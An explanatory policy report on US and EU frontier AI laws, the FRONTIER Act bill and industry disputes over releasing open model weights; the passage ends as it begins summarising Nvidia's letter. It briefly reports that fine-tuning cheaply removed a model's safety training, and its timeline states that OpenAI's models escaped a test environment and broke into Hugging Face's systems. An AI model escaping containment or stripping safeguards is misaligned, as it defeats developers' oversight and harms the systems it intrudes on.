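# Industry Responses to Binding Frontier AI Rules and the Dispute over Open-Weight Models

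## Frontier models, released weights and the companies involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024, California, New York and the European Union have adopted binding rules for them, which an authority can enforce with fines or court orders. Before that, governments had mostly relied on voluntary promises. The companies that build, host, supply or fund the models have fought some of these rules, helped to write others and endorsed a few. Some developers publish their trained models for anyone to download, and the industry also disagrees about how dangerous this is and whether the law should treat it differently from selling access to a model over the internet.

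### What weights are, and what changes when a developer releases them

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After training, the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. The files for Kimi K3, a Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 disputes, total about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

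Users of a closed model never hold that file. They send requests through an app or an API (a connection for other software) to a server that the developer or a partner controls, and get answers back. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, so medical or legal records can stay on site. They can also inspect its internals, shrink it, merge it with another model, retrain it, pass the result on, and keep using the same version indefinitely. Some closed developers blur this distinction slightly by selling retraining as a service. Researchers have used such a service to strip the protections from a closed model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that doing so is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can then reverse it.

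A developer gives up much of its control over a model when it releases the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which itself releases open-weight models. They accept that after release a developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. The developer also cannot recall the file. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can take a page down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that is a real barrier for casual misusers, but anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down.

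Developers that release a model's weights also lose the ability to update every copy. When Anthropic finds a new trick for getting past Claude's refusals, it can change what runs on its servers, and the fix reaches every user. Z.ai can respond to such a trick by publishing a better version of GLM, but the copies people have already downloaded stay the same unless they switch.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, about 42 billion of them active at a time, running on two Apple desktop computers. That weakens the argument, though less so for retraining, which takes much more hardware than running a model.

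### Open-weight and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people in the industry often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it and a licence that restricts users very little. Outsiders need a model's training data and training code to rebuild it or check what went into it, so the weights alone are not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the release options on a scale of openness. At the bottom are models that outsiders cannot use, followed by models available through apps and APIs, then open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, ranks higher because it came with data and code, but it had restrictions on use. A fully open model has everything published and no restrictions.

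Open-weight models have widely differing licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, under which high-revenue firms that resell access to the model need a separate agreement. The choice of licence can affect a developer's legal obligations, since the EU's AI Act relaxes certain duties for models under free and open-source licences.

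### Terms that the rules and the arguments rely on

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an existing model. A law firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own contracts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises work in which researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes accidentally weakens a model's refusals.

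Distillation means using one model's outputs to help train or improve another. For example, a developer might give a strong model a million programming problems and train a smaller model on the answers. The technique is standard across the industry, but it worries companies with closed models because it doesn't require access to weights. They object to large-scale distillation without permission.

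Legislators need to define which models a rule covers before anyone has tested them, and many use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while several US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but well below the US one. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, because a developer that distils a stronger model may achieve more with fewer operations. The European Commission has said that its threshold is under review.

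Marginal risk is the risk that a released model adds to what people could already do. A model that only repeats a laboratory protocol available through a search engine adds almost none, while one that can diagnose why a beginner's experiment keeps failing may add a lot. The fullest official definition is in *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The definition compares the release with closed models, other technologies (including less capable AI), and weights that are already public.

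Companies that favour open release support this test. Meta, Microsoft and GitHub urged NTIA to use it, but so did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which doesn't sell models. The test's weakness is that if each release is compared with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises this problem. NTIA noted that most research uses models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release.

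### Who earns money from what

"How a company makes money can help predict its position on open-weight AI," according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. This works well as a first guess.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to models whose weights they do not release. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A free model of nearly the same quality puts pressure on the prices these companies can charge.

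Mistral in France and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China give model weights away and try to earn money by selling hosted access to their models. Alibaba also rents out cloud computing. Some of these companies now want a share of what other hosts earn, which is the purpose of the revenue clauses in the newer licences, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), an analysis by a researcher who follows open models closely.

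Nvidia sells the chips on which most models run, and Microsoft rents out data centres full of them. Downloaded models need hardware as much as closed ones do, so both companies gain from more models of either kind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gains less directly, through the start-ups it funds, many of which build on other companies' models and would rather not depend on two or three suppliers.

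Hosts and foundations are also involved. Hugging Face stores and distributes open models and sells paid accounts and computing to the people who use them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, relies largely on dues from corporate members, several of which appear elsewhere in this report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its money from search deals, chiefly with Google, so its interest in open weights comes more from its mission than from sales.

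Many firms belong to more than one group. Google keeps its best Gemini models closed but also distributes other companies' weights through its cloud. Microsoft does the same and holds a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Amazon offers open weights on its cloud and is a major investor in Anthropic. At the end of July 2026, Amazon and Anthropic were notably absent from an industry letter defending open weights that OpenAI and Google had signed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* classifies Anthropic and OpenAI as closed and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as open, which is too simple for OpenAI and now misleading for Meta.

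### Whether Meta still releases its best weights

Meta became known in this field for Llama, a family of downloadable models, but in April 2026 it launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

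On 12 October, Meta introduced what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models", available through its API and its coding product. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies that model as version 1.2, behind the closed 1.3 and a generation behind Wonder. Lambert had already inferred this from Meta's earlier remarks. He judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, though weaker than Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Muse Spark Open's licence requires products to display "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement.

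In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Kitson pairs this with a recent podcast in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

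### Kinds of evidence about a company's position

Judging Meta by Zuckerberg's remark alone would misplace it, and most of these companies can be misread in the same way. A letter or blog post shows what a firm wants others to think it wants, and signing one takes little effort. Legal texts are firmer evidence because they fix what a company must do, but a finished statute doesn't show who asked for which clause. Requests for amendments and successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of that, because a company has to name the words it wants removed, though it may ask for more than it expects to get. Conduct under a rule is harder to fake, but a firm may comply faithfully with a law it tried to defeat. Spending shows how much an outcome matters to a company, but rarely which clause the money was for. Experiments and records of actual use help test whether a company's claims about danger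 are true, but they reveal little about its motives. Experiments can isolate what a model adds, though their conditions may not resemble real life. Usage data avoid that problem but miss whatever nobody noticed.

### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

Most of the dates from June to early August 2026 follow ComplexDiscovery.

- **February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for the largest models.
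- **July 2024:** The US Commerce Department recommends against restricting open weights, in NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 centred on transparency.
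- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **8 April 2026:** Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary pre-release access for the government.
- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot launches Kimi K3; the weights follow on 27 July.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.
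- **22 July 2026:** A White House official accuses Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, a charge that a Moonshot executive had denied the day before.
- **24 July 2026:** Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others publish their letter in defence of open weights.
- **27 July 2026:** Anthropic replies that it has never sought a ban and wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models.
- **28 July 2026:** An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appears with the signatures of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, by the count in Willison (2026).
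- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to enforce the general-purpose model rules.
- **12 and 15 October 2026:** Meta launches Muse Wonder as a closed model, then releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.
- **November 2026:** Concordia AI and Z.ai publish their risk framework for frontier open-weight models.

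## What the binding rules require and how they apply to released weights

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted binding rules for frontier models, and none of them forbids publishing weights as such. The state laws require developers to publish a written account of how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall the largest models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The federal FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that has not become law, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time.

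### The six texts compared

The table's entries for Illinois (SB 315) and the federal bill follow the wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also lists the penalties in the three state laws, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists their reporting deadlines. In the state rows, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

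| Text | Coverage | Publication duties | Audits | Incident deadline | Penalties | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100M to train; some expensive fine-tunes | Redacted safety protocol | Annual outside audit from 2026 | 72 hours | Up to 10% of training compute cost for violations causing harm or imminent danger; 30% for repeats | State attorney general | Vetoed September 2024 |
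| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Transparency report (all); frontier AI framework (large) | None | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Up to $1M per violation (large) | State attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 | As in SB 53 | None | 72 hours | Up to $1M; $3M for repeats | State attorney general; a financial services office writes rules | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
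| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 | As in SB 53; framework from 2028 | Annual outside audit from 2028 (large) | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Up to $1M; $3M for repeats | State attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; more duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 | Public training-data summary; documentation for regulators and downstream firms | No outside audit; developers must evaluate systemic-risk models | "Without undue delay" (systemic risk) | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15M, whichever is higher | European Commission | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
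| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26, in three tiers | Transparency report (all); framework (large and very large) | Annual audit (large and very large); IVO assessments (very large) | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Up to $1M per violation per day; $10M for breaching an emergency order | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Bill, not law |

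The enacted state laws share most of their wording. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. A company that promises to test whether its models can help with bioweapons breaks the law if it skips the tests, but a company that makes fewer promises has fewer obligations under its framework. The law firm DLA Piper says the laws focus on transparency and reporting and place few substantive limits on development. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the stricter state proposals failed while bills close to existing industry practice passed.

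Of the enacted US laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit. DLA Piper lists only the audits as starting in 2028, but the statute's framework requirement starts then too, so during 2027 Illinois will require transparency and incident reports but not a framework. In New York, Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states will bar a large developer from operating a frontier model there until it has filed a disclosure statement, which in Illinois must include details of its ownership.

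All the US texts depend on the 10^26 threshold, and some of the strongest open-weight models may fall below it. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active weights, so by the six-operations rule of thumb its training takes about 2.5 × 10^11 operations per token, and reaching 10^26 would take roughly 400 trillion tokens. Developers of recent open models have reported training sets in the tens of trillions of tokens. At 40 trillion, the total is about 10^25, the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adds to the count, perhaps a lot, so this is only a rough estimate for Meta's model. But a company could easily be a frontier developer because of its closed flagship and owe no transparency report for the open model it publishes alongside it.

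### Released weights under SB 1047, the EU Act and the state laws

SB 1047 addressed copies and modified versions most directly. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text limited this requirement to training runs and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies on other people's machines. CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says none of the newer state bills include it.

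The duties on derivatives would have been harder for open-weight developers to meet. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy that someone had fine-tuned below a set limit. The developer could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Someone who fine-tuned the model would have become a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

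The developer of a covered model would therefore have had to anticipate cheap fine-tuning of the kind that undid Llama 2's safety training, and take reasonable care to prevent the resulting harm. Refusals that a user can train away would hardly count as reasonable care. The developer of a dangerous model would have had to remove the dangerous capability, for instance by filtering the training data, or keep the weights private.

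The EU's AI Act has a narrow exemption for open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. A foreign developer that qualifies is also exempt from appointing a representative in the EU. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

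Some models fail the licence test regardless of their training compute. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said the exemption doesn't cover licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require separate commercial agreements. The revenue clauses in the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open appear to be restrictions of this kind. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no such restrictions, so Z.ai could rely on the exemption unless the model has systemic risk.

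The state laws contain no open-weight exemption. Illinois defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing weights. A developer that releases a new frontier model this way must provide the same transparency report as one that offers access through an API. The wording differs only for security, where the framework must cover protection of "unreleased" weights, since theft is not a concern once anyone can download them.

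The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit, to "nonpublic" weights, but treats two-stage releases differently. Its definition of a "substantial modification" includes releasing an existing model's weights if the release calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that launches a closed model in April and publishes the same weights in October would have to produce a second transparency report. In Illinois, the duty applies to a new model or a "substantially modified version", and identical weights are arguably neither.

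Incident reporting rules work poorly for released weights. Under the Illinois law and the federal bill, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A developer that cannot see how people use its model may never learn enough, so it may comply without reporting anything. Both texts also let members of the public report incidents, which helps a little.

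The federal bill also has a drafting problem. In Illinois, unauthorised access to or modification of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement and does not limit this definition to nonpublic weights. The sponsors presumably had hackers in mind, but read literally, the definition also covers a company that retrains a downloaded frontier model in breach of its licence. The original developer would have to report that modification within three days of finding out.

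### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, has since sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

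Every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. The higher tiers would depend on revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including affiliates. A large developer would have both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a very large developer would have both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Each tier would add duties to those of the tiers below it.

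Take three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each of which has trained a model above the compute line.

Alder has $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in development spending, so it is very large and must meet every duty in the bill. Birch has $200 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in development spending, which makes it large. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an outside auditor each year, send the government regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models, and register. Birch doesn't need an IVO because it is far below both top thresholds.

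Cedar has spent $2 billion, more than Birch, but its revenue is only $30 million, so it stays in the base tier. It must publish transparency reports, make no knowingly false statements in them and report critical safety incidents. It does not have to adopt a framework, undergo an audit or register. If it has no framework, its transparency reports need not cover risk assessments, because the bill requires them to cover only assessments made under the developer's framework.

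The revenue test favours companies that give their models away. If Birch and Cedar had trained equally dangerous models, Birch would face an annual audit because it sells access, while Cedar would avoid one by publishing its weights and earning little. Cedar's model might well be harder to control after release. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against Cedar, since such orders apply to any frontier developer.

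Birch also shows how the federal and state tiers differ. Its $200 million over three years is well short of $500 million in one year, so California, New York and Illinois would not treat it as large, and the FRONTIER Act would be the first of these US texts to require it to have a framework. If a rich parent company owned Cedar, the parent's revenue ought to count too. But the bill defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns Cedar directly. The Illinois text avoids this problem with the words "directly or indirectly".

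A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them, not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass new legislation to cover those models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the only basis for the post is a single line in the act's definitions.

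### Catastrophic risk in the bill

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident and arise in one of three ways: the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count because they are not a single incident. A fall in share prices would not count either, because the bill excludes it from property damage.

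Illinois's provision on "expert-level assistance" with weapons does not include cyber weapons. The federal wording refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". This brings a form of marginal risk into the law, and what counts as publicly available could matter a great deal for open weights. A separate exclusion removes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Under that exclusion, a developer could point to textbooks but not to a rival's open-weight model. The main definition does not rule out foundation models as sources, so a developer could argue that any help a downloadable model already gives is publicly available.

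Each developer could cite the previous release in its defence if courts count already public weights in the baseline, as NTIA does. If courts follow the exclusion instead, a second model that gives the same dangerous help as the first is still covered.

### IVO assessments

Large developers must have an auditor check that they follow their own framework. Very large developers must also have an IVO judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. An organisation applying for an IVO licence must propose its own methods to the Under Secretary.

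The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would then have seven more days to give its opinion of that response. A redacted report would have to be public within 30 days. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to file a further report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

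The bill penalises a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention rejecting the IVO's recommendations. A developer could describe a weak plan on time, receive a public opinion that the plan is inadequate, and proceed without changing it. Regulations might close some of this gap, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, the government can use its strongest remedy only when a risk is imminent.

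The developer would choose its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. But an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. It would face almost no private lawsuits, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune except for wilful misconduct leading to death or serious injury.

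### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process starts with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 1 March. Alder has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If Alder requests one the same day, the Secretary must decide by 31 March, and the provisional order ends within seven days of the decision, by 7 April at the latest. If Alder never requests a hearing, the order expires after 45 days, on 15 April. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, with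 written findings, before the provisional one ends. A final order issued on 7 April would last 90 days, until 6 July, and the Secretary could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding for each renewal.

Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional claims. They could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who disobeyed the order could face a civil penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful. The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

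### Whether a start-up that modifies a released model becomes a frontier developer

The bill's wording doesn't settle this. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power. The computing power counted for a frontier model includes what was used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

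If Cedar publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^23, one two-thousandth as much, the start-up's obligations depend on whose operations count. One reading adds the two figures together. The fine-tuned model is then a frontier model, and the start-up, having trained the latest version, is a frontier developer that must publish transparency reports and can receive emergency orders. On the other reading, a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, and the start-up falls far short of that.

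The narrower reading, which counts only the training a company did itself, seems better. The definition of a frontier developer ties computing power to the training that the entity did, and "the developer" most naturally means the same company throughout. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, also described the bill as aimed at "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But this reading leaves a loophole. If one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has exceeded the threshold alone.

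The definition of "substantial modification" adds to the problem because it covers a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or a release of weights, which may involve no training. A start-up could therefore substantially modify a model in the bill's sense without coming any closer to 10^26 operations. "The frontier developer of such model" would then be responsible for the transparency report, and that may be Cedar, even though Cedar had nothing to do with the change. The Under Secretary would have to set criteria for which modifications are substantial, but those criteria would not determine who counts as the developer.

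The Illinois law has nearly the same wording and the same ambiguity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. That protects most start-ups, but it doesn't clearly protect one that retrains the weights. New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, but the final text leaves out this test.

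Under SB 1047, someone who modified a model would have taken on a developer's duties above a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Cedar's model, that would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, 700 times what the start-up used.

The FRONTIER Act's section on state law uses a much broader definition. It blocks states from placing new duties on "artificial intelligence developers" for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and that term includes anyone who trains or owns a model. The start-up could therefore be exempt from these state duties as an AI developer, even though it has no federal duties because it is not a frontier developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the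 California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets.

### What a suspension order can do after the download

Suppose Cedar publishes its weights on Monday, thousands of people download them, and on Friday researchers show that the model gives non-experts effective help with a dangerous virus. An emergency order could require Cedar to take down its files, shut down its own hosted service and stop work on later versions. The order would bind Cedar, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them.

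That last group probably includes a cloud company that hosts the model under a revenue-sharing deal with Cedar. Hugging Face would take a risk by keeping Cedar's official page online after learning of the order. A hospital that runs its own copy and has no further contact with Cedar seems to be outside the order, as does a stranger who uploads the files elsewhere. Even if they know about the order, neither is acting with Cedar in any ordinary sense.

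Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers versions that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs or weights. This extension does not bind any additional people. Cedar could not escape the order by renaming a lightly retrained copy, but an unrelated fine-tuner could carry on unless the Secretary treated it as a frontier developer and issued a separate order. The ambiguity about start-ups would matter most in that decision. Even the broad reading would not cover people running an unmodified copy, since they have trained nothing.

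An order may still be useful after a release, because many users can't run a very large model themselves and would lose access if the main hosted services shut down. The order would do little about a well-equipped group that already has the files. It could also hurt ordinary users if it stopped Cedar from publishing a safer version, so a sensible Secretary would allow Cedar to publish one.

The best time to act is before the weights are public, but the bill gives the government little warning. A developer can publish its transparency report "concurrently with" deployment, so Cedar could post the report and the weights at the same time. The government would have more time if a company first launched a model through an API, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing the weights. For a very large developer, an IVO with continuing access might also learn of a planned release,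 but Cedar is in the base tier and has no IVO.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If people have already downloaded the weights, a recall could be little more than a request to delete them.

### Foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", even if it has no office in the United States. A Chinese company that sells API access to American customers would very likely be covered. One that only posts free weights on an American website has a better argument that it is not covered, though the bill's definition of a model includes those "made available or used" in such commerce.

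New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", which would include a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan. According to DLA Piper, the California and Illinois laws set no minimum level of activity in the state. The EU's AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a model on the EU market. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU even if the weights are free.

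A penalty of $1 million a day is hard to collect from a company with no American assets, staff or customers, and a US court cannot easily compel such a company to publish a framework. Moonshot and Alibaba do sell services abroad, so a foreign regulator could threaten that revenue. If a developer only publishes files, the most practical way to enforce the FRONTIER Act would be through its power over American hosts that work with the developer and know of an order. American open-weight developers would have to comply in full, while a foreign competitor could still let Americans download the same model from a server outside the country.

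## Open letters and position papers on open-weight models

Foreign models that Americans can download also prompted the AI industry's largest public statement on open weights. On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Axios reporter Maria Curi wrote that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. According to a summary of her report by PPC Land, a marketing trade site, one option was to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Another was to let US companies host Chinese models only if they accepted liability for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked each attempt, but Kimi K3 had strengthened the case for acting. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter opposing restrictions. Most of its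 arguments were several years old.

### Earlier statements, 2019 to 2025

The closed developers' warnings came first. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because it feared misuse. In March 2023 it published GPT-4 without describing the model's design or training, citing both competition and safety. Two months later its leaders proposed international inspections for the most powerful systems, but said that open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should be exempt. That July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the scaling-up of open models was heading down a very dangerous path. These warnings were forecasts, as the open models of 2023 were well behind GPT-4 and neither company could point to a catastrophe that an open model had caused.

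Mozilla organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories were mostly individuals rather than companies, and included Meta's Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

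Mark Zuckerberg made a more commercial case in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. His essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that most servers now run. He wrote that developers want to retrain models on their own data without depending on a supplier. He acknowledged that open release also served Meta, which did not want a rival's closed platform to constrain its products and did not make its money by selling access to models. He argued that large institutions running strong models would be able to hold off individuals with less computing power. He also doubted that secrecy would keep models from China, since a spy could carry a model's weights out on a thumb drive. Meta now sells access to its best models through an API, so his argument that this was not its business no longer applies.

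OpenAI moved toward open weights in 2025. Early that year, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about publishing weights. According to Willison, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" but that not all colleagues agreed and it was not a top priority. The company released two open-weight models that August. The headline of Goldman's (2025) report, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, also described OpenAI as keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps".

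### The argument of the July 2026 letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) starts with the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, and says that the United States faces a similar choice about AI. It then makes several claims about the effects of open weights.

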